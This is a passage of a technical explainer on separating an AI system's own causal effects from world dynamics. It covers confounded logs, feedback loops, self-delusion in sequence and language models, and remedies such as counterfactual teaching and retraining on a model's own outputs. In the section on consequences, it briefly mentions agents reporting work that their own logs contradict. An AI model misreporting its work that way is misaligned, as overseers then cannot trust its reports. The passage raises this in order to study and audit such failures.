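# Separating an AI's Own Causal Influence from World Dynamics in Its Learned Models

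## Why an agent's own effects are hard to see in its data

Many AI systems learn from records of their own actions. A recommender trains on the clicks that followed its recommendations, a robot on logs of its own movements, and a lender's scoring model on loans approved using earlier scores. These records mix changes that the system's actions caused with changes that would have happened anyway. Separating the two is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen under different actions. More data often does not help, because the factors that led the system to act tend to affect the outcome too. Actions and outcomes are then correlated in the data whether or not the actions caused the outcomes.

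The predicting part of such a system is often a *world model*: a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. People use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This includes both passive models, which learn regularities from observation alone, and action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an action. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model meant for decisions has the harder job of predicting what would happen if the agent took a given series of actions from a given history. Often the agent has never taken those actions in that situation.

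A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed so far. The *behaviour policy* is the one that chose the actions recorded in a dataset. It may be a human demonstrator's habits, an earlier version of the system being trained, or a mixture. When a system retrains on its own log, each version's policy becomes the behaviour policy for the next.

### Observing an action and setting it

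In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A farmer wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects the slipperiness of the pavement. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls. Days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes therefore come mostly from the seasons in which it runs that long, and their rainfall is typical of those seasons rather than of the whole year.

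The expression P(slippery | sprinkler = 10 minutes) gives the probability that the pavement is slippery on days when the sprinkler runs for ten minutes. P(slippery | do(sprinkler = 10 minutes)) gives the probability if someone set the timer to ten minutes regardless of the season. The do(·) marks an *intervention*, which sets an action from outside so that the action carries no information about what usually prompts it. The season is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the action and what happens afterwards. An agent needs the interventional probability to plan, but it can read only the ordinary conditional probability directly from its log.

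Measuring an action's effect also requires a *counterfactual baseline*, which is what would have happened if the system had done something else or nothing. A log records only what did happen, so the baseline has to come from another source. For example, if a user saw a recommendation, the log does not show what that user would have done without it, so the comparison usually relies on other users who did not see it.

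### Influence overstated: a film recommender

Suppose a service has one film to promote, and half of its users are fans of that kind of film.

| Group | Share of users | Chance of watching if not shown the film | Chance of watching if shown it | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 50% | 0.80 | 0.82 | Shows it |
| Others | 50% | 0.20 | 0.22 | Does not show it |

Recommending the film to any user raises that user's chance of watching it by 2 percentage points, but the system recommends it only to fans. In its log, users who saw the recommendation watched at a rate of 0.82 and users who did not watched at 0.20, a gap of 62 points. Two of those points are the recommendation's effect, and the other 60 are the difference between fans and everybody else, which existed before the system recommended anything. The interventional probabilities differ by only 2 points. P(watch | do(show))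 is the average of 0.82 for fans and 0.22 for everybody else, which is 0.52, and P(watch | do(not show)) is the average of 0.80 and 0.20, which is 0.50. Ten million more rows of the same log would only make the estimate of the 62-point gap more precise.

Two separate conditions fail here. *Exchangeability* means that, given what the learner sees, the choice of action is independent of how each action would turn out. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes it in terms of groups. If the treated people had gone untreated, they would have fared the same on average as the untreated people did. Fans left alone would have watched at a rate of 0.80, not 0.20, so the two groups of users are not exchangeable.

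Recording who is a fan fixes that problem if taste is the only thing that separates the groups. But the data still violate *positivity*, the condition that every action being compared had some chance of being taken in every situation considered. Every fan saw the recommendation and nobody else did, so there is nothing to compare within either group. Suppose the system instead recommends the film to nine in ten fans and one in ten of the others. The raw gap is still 50 points (0.76 against 0.26), but each group now includes both people who saw the recommendation and people who did not. Within either group the gap is 2 points, which is the correct effect. Weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of its action gives the same figure.

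The third condition, consistency, requires the recorded action to be the same well-defined action as the one under consideration. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, notes that the observed and interventional distributions are the same when all three conditions hold. *Causal Inference* calls these conditions "often heroic" outside randomised experiments. Exchangeability is the difficult one because the data cannot confirm it. The same table of treatments and outcomes could come from a helpful, harmful or useless treatment, depending on how an unrecorded risk factor is distributed between the groups.

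### Influence hidden: a thermostat

The opposite error, in which a model misses a real effect, is just as easy to produce. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and each unit of fuel warms the room 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature. On three days when it is 10, 0 and −10 degrees outdoors, the thermostat burns one, two and three units of fuel. The room is at 20 degrees each day, so a model fitted only to fuel use and room temperature would estimate that heating has no effect. If someone relied on that model and turned the furnace off on the third day, the room would fall to −10 degrees.

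The structure is the same as in the film example, except that the confounding has the opposite sign, so it offsets the effect instead of adding to it as the 60 points of prior taste added to the 2 points of effect. Each extra unit of fuel adds 10 degrees, but the thermostat burns it only when the weather is 10 degrees colder, and the two cancel exactly.

A controller is meant to cancel disturbances, so exact cancellation is not an accident of round numbers. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that holds a variable steady against random disturbances. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled, indistinguishable from zero, and of −0.999 with the disturbance, on which it had no effect. In the heating case, the disturbance is the weather, so correlation alone would suggest that the furnace makes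 it colder outside. The pattern persists when the controller's settings change and when more data is collected. Any method of causal discovery that relies on causally connected variables being correlated will therefore fail here.

A thermostat's log can still be useful for estimating the effect of heating. Cosma Shalizi's classroom exercise *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) adds a record of the outdoor temperature and makes the householder slightly imprecise in setting the heating. With enough data, an ordinary regression of indoor temperature on the weather and the heating then recovers the true effects. The imprecision matters because it supplies positivity, meaning that the heating varies a little even when the weather is the same. With perfect control, the heating would be an exact function of the weather, and no regression could separate their effects. Better control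 therefore leaves less variation from which to estimate the controller's influence.

Confounding can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Doctors tend to give scarce donor hearts to the sickest patients, and *Causal Inference* describes how a transplant that lowers the risk of death could therefore appear to raise it, with a risk ratio of 1.1 in observational data.

### Three routes of entanglement

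An agent's effects can be hard to separate from other causes in its data for at least three reasons. The agent may choose its actions using information the model lacks. Its actions may also determine which data get recorded, or change the people or things the model describes.

Missing information caused the errors in the film and thermostat examples, and the same problem can arise inside a single agent. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy case. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal chances. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. The agent can see which bear it has met, and in the past it has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies. To save computation, its world model predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone,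 without the bear. The type of bear is therefore a confounder that the agent observed but the model leaves out. In the data, "visit the forest, then hug" goes with a reward close to 1, but the expected reward for hugging whichever bear appears is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5), or 0.25. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a plan based on the model still sends it to the forest, where the best expected reward it can get is 0.5.

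The designers of an agent can remedy this version of the problem, which doctors and economists rarely can, because they control the agent's internals and can feed the model whatever the policy used. Yu and colleagues therefore think that conditioning on the log is enough in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups, provided the log also covers the relevant actions. It is generally not enough when a model learns from videos of people, because nobody recorded the actions and a second model has to infer them.

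Agents built on large language models often work in the less favourable setting. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, describe an agent that has often seen a payment update followed by a shipment. If some hidden factor usually drives both, the agent may have learned the sequence accurately and still predict the wrong result when it changes the payment itself. They prove that, in a linear model, even the best predictor of the observed data has a minimum error under intervention that more observational data cannot remove. This error grows with the square of the hidden factor's strength. A related confusion, self-delusion, occurs when a system treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact.

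Selective recording distorts data even when nothing about the decision is hidden. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from research on automated decisions. Hiring algorithms learn about the skills only of candidates who got the job, credit models learn about repayment only from people who got the loan, and predictive policing records crime only where officers patrol. If two districts have equal crime but officers patrol only one, the log will contain crime only in that district. These are *feedback loops*, cycles in which a system retrains on behaviour that its earlier outputs influenced. Users can also remove themselves from the data. If a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers and they stop using it, later training data come from native speakers, which makes the failure hard to detect.

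In the remaining case, the action changes the person being modeled. A lender's model rates an applicant as high risk, so the lender charges a higher interest rate on the loan, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the training data gain another example of a risky applicant, with no record of how much of the risk the lender added. Pagan and colleagues give a similar account of news recommenders whose articles shift readers' opinions. They distinguish this from a milder effect, in which only the measurement changes. The time a user spends on a kind of content depends on what the system recommends, so a profile built from viewing time will change even if the user's interests do not. The two effects can look identical in the log.

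Real systems can combine all three. The film service picks viewers based on a taste its model may not record, collects ratings only from people who watched, and may turn some of them into fans. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it.

### Consequences and kinds of evidence

The most direct consequence is a wrong world model. The model may misjudge the size of an action's effect or ignore the action altogether, a failure that *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) traces to data in which the situation nearly determines the action. These errors carry over into *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each action contributed to a later outcome. Based on the raw log, the film recommender would get credit for 62 points when it contributed 2, and the furnace would get none for keeping the house habitable. An agent that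 describes its own impact from such a record will sincerely give a false account. Agents can also give cruder false accounts, reporting work that their own records contradict.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these failures, and each supports different conclusions. Mathematical results establish what any learner could recover from a log under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for a given product. In a controlled test, researchers change the action they feed to a model and compare its prediction with what the environment does. The result is decisive for that model and that environment. In simulations of recommenders, as in the film example, the true effect is known exactly because somebody wrote it down, but the users are invented. Randomised experiments on live platforms measure effects on real people, but only for one service over one period, and they usually require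 the company's cooperation. Audits compare what an agent reported with what its logs show it did. They can catch a claim of work never done, but a log of actions does not contain the counterfactual baseline, so an agent can report its work accurately and still misestimate the difference it made.

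## Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

In the forest example, the agent could see which bear it had met, but its world model lacked that information. A related error arises when a model learns from experts who know something it never observes. To predict an expert's next action, the model should treat the expert's past actions as evidence of what the expert knows. When the model chooses the actions itself, they are no longer evidence, because it chose them without knowing the hidden fact. If it still treats them as evidence, it becomes confident about that fact without justification, an error called *self-delusion*.

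Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, made the argument for sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence and include today's language models. Ortega and Braun (2010) had earlier illustrated the idea in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* with a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses it to generate simulated data. She would never treat the simulated data as further evidence, since they only reflect what the model already contains. But if the source of the original data responds to her simulated values, she needs those values to interpret the response, though she still can't conclude anything from the fact that her model produced them. Similarly, an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

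### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, and θ is the number of the box it is in. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records that include the expert's choice, a, and what the expert found, o, but leave out θ.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

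P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

Now suppose the model plays. It samples a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, the formula above applies unchanged, and it again predicts the prize with certainty. It would be just as certain if it had sampled box 2, yet it finds the frog in half of all games.

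The fault is in the term P(a | θ), which is the chance that the expert would open box a given where the prize is. That term describes a chooser who knows θ. The coin did not know θ, so its chance of picking box 1 was ½ wherever the prize was. With the correct term in place,

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The chance of a prize is then the average over the two possible locations:

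P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The same difference appears after the model has seen an outcome. Here are the two posteriors, the updated probabilities of θ, up to a constant that makes them sum to one:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening removes the action's likelihood, P(a | θ), and keeps everything else. This follows a general rule that Kaddour and colleagues call truncated factorisation. Setting a variable from outside deletes that variable's own factor from the joint probability and leaves the other factors unchanged. The model still updates fully on the outcome. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first formula gives zero divided by zero, because the model was already certain that box 1 held the prize and so gave the frog zero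 probability.

If the model can see θ, the two formulas make the same predictions, because the action gives no further information about θ. The correction also depends on knowing what causes what. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The records would look exactly the same as before, with a prize in every opened box, but now the player would be right to feel certain of finding the prize.

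### A five-armed bandit by hand

The boxes are an extreme case because the expert never errs. Ortega and colleagues also use a noisier problem, a five-armed bandit, which is a slot machine whose arms pay out at different rates. Each arm is equally likely to be the best one. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

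Suppose the model's first pull is arm 3, and it pays nothing.

| Best arm | Prior | Chance the expert pulls arm 3 | Chance that arm 3 pays nothing | Posterior, conditioning | Posterior, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 1/5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| Each other arm | 1/5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1/6 | 3/13 |

For conditioning, the products are 1/5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 for arm 3 and 1/5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 for each of the other four. They sum to 0.09, and 0.03/0.09 is 1/3. For intervening, the products are 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.15 for each of the others. They sum to 0.65, and 0.05/0.65 is 1/13. A failed pull should lower the model's confidence in arm 3, but conditioning raises it. The choice alone favours arm 3 by six to one, and the missing reward counts against it by only three to one, so each failure doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm. Three failures in a row would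 raise the probability to 2/3.

A wrong belief can sustain itself even when the model tries other arms. Suppose the model is nearly certain that arm 3 is best when arm 1 is. Imitating the expert, it pulls arm 3 in 60% of rounds and arm 1 in 10%. Each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds of arm 3 over arm 1 by six, and each pull of arm 1 divides them by six. The rewards mostly favor arm 1, but they shift the odds by a factor of only three. On average, the model's own choices add 0.90 per round to the natural log odds of arm 3 over arm 1, while the rewards subtract only 0.38.

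Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one run with conditioning, the agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times and never tried arm 1, although it won only five rewards in total. In another it settled mostly on arm 2, and in the remaining run it found arm 1. In all three runs with intervening, the agent tried several arms early on and chose arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds. These six short runs illustrate the mechanism but are far too few to show how often it misleads a model.

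Ortega and Braun's earlier experiment was larger and simpler. An agent faced one of two possible worlds. In one, the expert suited to that world output a 1 in 90% of rounds and the environment output a 1 in 60%. In the other, the rates were 10% and 40%. An agent that treated its own output as evidence would therefore count each output as favoring one world by nine to one, while a real observation favored one by only 1.5 to one. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the agent that conditioned on its outputs sometimes settled on the wrong world, while the agent that treated them as interventions always settled on the right one.

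That second agent follows what Ortega and Braun call the Bayesian control rule. It keeps a weight on each candidate expert, draws one at random according to the weights, and does what that expert would do. It revises the weights only when an observation arrives. Ortega and Braun prove in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010) that, under mild assumptions, such an agent converges on the behaviour of the expert suited to its actual environment.

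### A language model's own words

For a language model, actions and observations are both tokens, the words or pieces of words that it reads and writes. People wrote most of its training text, and they knew things the text does not state, such as what they intended or what they had just looked up. Let θ stand for all of that. Suppose a user supplies the first word x₁, the model generates x₂, and the user supplies x₃. Before predicting the fourth word, the model should update on

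P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

Ordinary next-word prediction includes a further factor, P(x₂ | θ, x₁), as though an informed person had written the second word too.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking a model who wrote a certain research paper. The model cannot identify the author and guesses "Maxwell". That guess becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what comes next. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author and adds further detail. On this account, some of what people call hallucination is self-delusion of this kind.

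The argument applies to guesses, not to everything a model writes for itself. If a model works out a long sum step by step, its intermediate results deserve some trust because they are calculated from figures it has, whereas the name Maxwell was not based on any information.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A model could avoid the error by keeping an explicit probability for every value of θ and leaving out the action term. But large sequence models learn a single function from the history to the next item, with no separate action term to remove. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training signal.

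For each of many training tasks, the trainer draws a θ and shows it to an expert but not to the model. When an observation is due, the model predicts it, the environment produces it, and the model receives a penalty of −log P(o), which is large if the model gave the actual observation a low probability. This is *factual teaching*. When an action is due, the model predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows θ and has seen the same history, reveals what it would have done. The penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the expert's action, which the trainer then discards. This is *counterfactual teaching*, since the penalty depends on an action that never took place.

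The bandit shows why this works. The expert tends to pull the best arm, so arm 3 is the best arm in one third of the recordings of the expert that begin with an unrewarded pull of arm 3. A model trained on those recordings learns that the expert will pull arm 3 next with probability 0.27, which is correct for the expert. If the model makes the first pull itself, without knowing θ, arm 3 is best in only one thirteenth of the episodes that begin with the same unrewarded pull. The expert would then pull arm 3 next with probability 0.14, and the model learns that probability. The model doesn't need to be taught about causality, because its past actions in this training data are uninformative about θ. Ortega and colleagues prove that the method yields the interventional probabilities in general, provided the model is flexible enough to represent them.

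The scheme resembles DAgger, an established algorithm in which an expert labels the situations a learner gets into. DAgger was designed to correct a different problem, in which a learner's small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered. A learner that predicted the expert perfectly would have little need for that correction. But when θ is hidden, the bias remains no matter how much data the learner has or how well it predicts the expert.

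Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who knows θ and will answer questions about histories the learner produced, even when the learner acted foolishly. For language models, it also needs two versions of every token, one for when the model writes it and one for when someone else does. Three binary symbols have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol can be either the model's own or someone else's, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each.

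Recorded demonstrations cannot, in general, replace the expert. Suppose a recording begins with a pull of arm 1, but the model in training picks arm 3. The recording does not show what would have happened after arm 3. The trainer could switch to a recording that begins with arm 3, but those come disproportionately from tasks in which arm 3 is best, so switching restores the correlation that training was supposed to remove. This happens even if the dataset contains every possible sequence. The problem is a case of hidden confounding in logged data, and Ortega and colleagues left it open.

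### Learning the hidden variable from the environment

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the expert's answers with access to the environment. Its motivating example is a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. The drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down when they expect ice, even if they cannot see any. The car has no forecast, and may infer from its own high speed that there is no ice on the road.

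The method has two stages and does not require querying the expert. In the first, the learner acts in the environment and trains a network to estimate the hidden variable θ from what happened. The estimate has to help predict how the environment responds to actions. Since the learner cannot see θ, its actions carry no information about θ, so the network learns to rely on the responses alone. In the second stage, the network estimates θ for each stored expert recording, and the learner trains a policy to copy the expert given that estimate. Once deployed, the learner alternates between updating its estimate and acting on it.

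Vuorio and colleagues tested this on the same five-armed bandit, with episodes of 100 pulls and ten independent training runs per method. A network with memory trained by plain imitation behaved almost identically to the conditioning formula, and it did much worse than the expert once it chose its own arms. This is firmer evidence than the six printed runs, because here a trained network acquired the delusion from ordinary supervised learning. The new method closely matched the interventional formula.

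They then built three harder tasks. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped. In the other two, a simulated running robot had an unknown target speed and a four-legged robot had an unknown destination. The expert knew the hidden fact, while the learner had at most a noisy hint. Plain imitation fell far short of a learner that was told the hidden fact. The new method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third, without DAgger's access to the expert. A rival approach, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains on it, beat plain imitation only on the lander.

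These tasks show that the problem can occur in fairly complex control and that a remedy exists. They provide little evidence of how common the problem is, because Vuorio and colleagues added randomness to the environments to make the expert's actions more informative than the environment's responses. They also assumed that the hidden variable stays fixed throughout an episode, which would not hold on a long drive with patches of ice.

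They also partly answered the open problem about recordings. Recordings alone are enough if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, θ is fixed within each, and every action is tried infinitely often in every situation (the positivity condition). One can then work out from each recording how the environment behaves, separately from how the expert behaves, and use only the environment's behavior as evidence about θ. The bandit expert would qualify because it pulls every arm at least a tenth of the time. The prize-or-frog expert never opens the wrong box, so its recordings fail the positivity condition, and adding more of them would not help.

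### Retraining on one's own actions

Douglas and colleagues argue that a simpler remedy is already widely used: training a predictive model further on records of its own actions and their results. Those actions were chosen without knowledge of θ, so the new data lack the false link between action and hidden fact, and the model unlearns it. They point out that common ways of turning a raw language model into an assistant, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, involve training on the model's own outputs.

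They demonstrated this with a padlock of 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were always the same, and the last five changed from game to game. The expert players knew the whole code, so they always opened the lock on the first try. A small model trained on their games learned that the lock opens once a player has flipped the last switches, and it predicted the same after flipping them itself. Douglas and colleagues then trained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. This made it much better at predicting whether it had opened the lock. The KL divergence between its predicted and actual chances of success, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

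Training a model on its own outputs helps when the world, or a well-informed judge, has had a chance to contradict them. In the padlock game, the new data recorded whether the lock opened. A web page containing the model's guess about Maxwell records no such check, so the next model will learn from it as if somebody who knew the answer had written it. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into its training corpus as ordinary text, retraining will only confirm its delusions. This is compatible with the padlock result because ordinary text carries no outcome labels.

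Douglas and colleagues also describe a problem related to self-delusion, in which a model treats its own move as evidence about who is playing. In their card game, a player who picks three diamonds in a row always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most don't pick two more, so two thirds of the random players who win started with a heart. A model trained on random players and asked to play like a winner will tend to start with a heart, even though it would have picked two more diamonds and won if it had started with one. In effect, it chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random.

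Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on the model's own successful games removes this error in the limit. In a test on noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The measured mismatch for those games did not fall, though the proof guarantees a fall only in the limit. Both demonstrations used small models on invented games, and they name full-scale language models as the next step.

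### When the error is small

The main reason not to worry too much comes from Ortega and colleagues. If observations are rich enough to reveal θ, a model's own actions can distort its beliefs only slightly, and they expect this to be true in many practical domains. In the bandit, suppose the best arm gave a reward 99% of the time and the others 1%. After one unrewarded pull of arm 3, the probability that arm 3 is best would be 1.5% with conditioning and 0.25% with intervening. The first figure is six times the correct one, but the model would switch to another arm in either case.

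Vuorio and colleagues tested this by varying how random the expert and the environment were. Conditioning did about as well as the expert where the expert was noisier than the environment. It failed where a reliable expert, the kind people most want to imitate, worked in a noisy environment, because the expert's choices were then the best available clue to θ.

The reply works better for some uses of language models than for others. An agent that runs code sees an error message soon after a wrong guess. But a model writing a long answer from memory receives no observations while it writes, so its evidence about who wrote the paper should be the same at the end of the answer as at the start, however many sentences about Maxwell it has written.

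### Tests on language models

There is little direct evidence of self-delusion in large language models. A direct test would use a fact that the writers of the training text knew but the model lacks. It would compare the probability the model assigns to a guess about that fact before and after it outputs the guess. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure related things.

One group of tests measures whether models defer too much to their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), models often corrected an error that appeared to come from somebody else but left the same error in their own output. This "blind spot" was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%, according to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).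 The theory would predict an effect in this direction, since a model's own words ought to carry less authority than an outsider's. But the models had the information they needed to catch these errors, so no hidden fact was involved. Tsui's explanation is that training text seldom shows writers correcting themselves.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes a little closer. At 240 points in models' reasoning about moves on a grid, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid had shown a different move to be correct. No second look had taken place, but the models' preferences still shifted towards the named move, mainly because of what the sentence said rather than because text was added. The researchers wrote that sentence, though, and a model's own words may affect it differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*,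 found that models trained as assistants continue their own text with more confidence than other models' text, whereas a raw predictive model shows no such difference.

The most thorough experiment is by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even under a scoring rule that did not penalise models for starting from a wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free record but still got worse as the errors increased. This looks more like the card game than the prize and the frog, in that the earlier answers suggest a careless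 writer and the model continues as that writer would.

Versions of the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This fits Douglas and colleagues' claim that training a model on its own outputs removes the problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training makes models aim at success instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the reasoning models worked out each turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the history reduced the effect in ordinary models too. The experiment does not show whether the reasoning models learned to discount their earlier answers as evidence or just did not use them at all.

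## What recorded behaviour can reveal about the effects of actions

Self-delusion is an error in how a model interprets its own choices while it acts. A related problem arises earlier, when a world model learns the effects of actions from a log. The model learns P(y | h, a), the probability of outcome y in records with history h and action a, but planning requires P(y | h, do(a)), the probability of y if the agent sets the action to a after history h.

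Yu's derivation shows how exchangeability, consistency and positivity together make the two equal. Let Y(a) be the outcome that action a would produce in a given case, whether or not anyone took it. Then

P(y | h, do(a)) = P(Y(a) = y | h) = P(Y(a) = y | h, a) = P(y | h, a).

The second equality uses exchangeability. The third uses consistency, which makes Y(a) the recorded outcome wherever the demonstrator chose a. Positivity ensures that the last two expressions are defined, because if the demonstrator never chose a after history h, the log has no records to average. Yu assumes unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model throughout, so the results that follow concern limits of the log and would apply to a network of any size.

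### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a demonstrator always takes action 0 and always gets outcome 0. The log would be the same whether action 1 led to outcome 0 or outcome 1. This failure of positivity is easy to spot because action 1 never appears in the log.

A hidden confounder is harder to notice. In Yu's second construction, the demonstrator sees a fair coin flip that is missing from the log, and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. The outcome copies the action in world A, but in world B it copies the coin and the action has no effect.

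| World | Log on tails | Log on heads | Chance of outcome 1 under do(action 1) | Chance of outcome 1 under do(action 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outcome copies the action | Action 0, outcome 0 | Action 1, outcome 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: outcome copies the coin | Action 0, outcome 0 | Action 1, outcome 1 | ½ | ½ |

The demonstrator fully controls the outcome in world A and has no control over it in world B, yet the two worlds produce identical logs. Each action appears in half the records, so positivity holds and only exchangeability fails. A learner could tell the worlds apart by tossing its own coin to choose actions. In world A the outcome would match its action every time, while in world B the chance of ten matches in a row is 1 in 1,024.

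Yu also works out what this kind of ignorance can cost. The demonstrator now always takes action 0, which pays ½. Action 1 pays 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad one. A learner with only the log must take action 1 with the same probability, p, in both worlds, because it has the same information in both. *Regret* is the gap between the best achievable payoff and the learner's own:

Good world: 1 − [p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½] = ½(1 − p)

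Bad world: ½ − [p × 0 + (1 − p) × ½] = ½p

Raising p lowers the first regret and raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest at p = ½, where both are ¼, so every learner restricted to the log has a worst-case regret of at least ¼. A system that imitates the demonstrator has p = 0 and a worst-case regret of ½. A learner that tries action 1 once can tell which world it is in and act with no further regret.

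The calculation leaves out the loss from the trial, which is ½ in the bad world and could be far larger if action 1 were dangerous. It also gives the learner no prior knowledge. An engineer who understood the machinery might have good reason to expect one world over the other, but that reason would come from outside the log.

### Predicting a future and then inferring the action

Some robot controllers predict a future, such as the next few seconds of video, and then infer an action that goes with it. Yu calls them world-action models. Yu proves that if they train only on demonstrations and sample futures as often as those futures occurred in the data, they take each action exactly as often as the demonstrator did, even though they may appear to choose actions for their consequences.

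The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Let π(a | h) be the behaviour policy, and suppose the three conditions hold, so that P(y | h, a) is the real effect of the action. The inverse-dynamics model, which infers the action from the future, learns

P(a | h, y) = π(a | h) × P(y | h, a) / Σ_b π(b | h) × P(y | h, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The behaviour policy appears as the prior, so the answer depends on the demonstrator's habits as well as on what the actions do.

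Suppose people teaching a robot to lift a cup use grip A 90% of the time and grip B 10%. Grip A works half the time and grip B always works. The forecaster learns that lifts succeed with probability 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. Given a successful lift, the inverse model assigns grip A a probability of 0.45/0.55, or 82%, even though grip B is twice as reliable. Given a failure, it assigns grip A a probability of 1. Sampling successes and failures at their natural rates therefore produces grip A with probability 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.90, the same rate at which the teachers used it.

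A designer could feed the inverse model only successful futures. The robot would then use grip A 82% of the time and succeed in 59% of lifts, slightly better than the teachers' 55%. If the robot instead compared the two grips directly, it would choose grip B and succeed every time.

The trained model does contain the information for that comparison. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

P(y | h, a) = P(y | h) × P(a | h, y) / π(a | h),

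which for a successful lift with grip B is 0.55 × 0.182 / 0.10 = 1. Dividing by the behaviour policy removes the teachers' habits. So the same network can imitate or plan, depending on whether the system samples a future or fixes each candidate action in turn and compares the results. Planning in this way still depends on the three conditions. It also tends to lead the system into situations the teachers never reached, where the log offers no support.

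Yu's equivalence does not prevent world-action models from working better than plain imitators in practice. Learning to predict video may give a network better representations of motion and contact, and it lets the network use recordings that a plain imitator cannot. A higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that a controller has learned the effects of its actions.

### Forecasts that leave out the action

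A forecaster that receives the history but not the candidate action has to give one answer for all actions. Yu calculates the resulting error using the KL divergence between the true outcome distribution for each action and the forecast g. If ρ(a) is the share of the test devoted to action a, and P̄ is the average of the outcome distributions weighted by those shares, then

average error = Σ_a ρ(a) × KL(P(· | h, do(a)) ‖ P̄) + KL(P̄ ‖ g).

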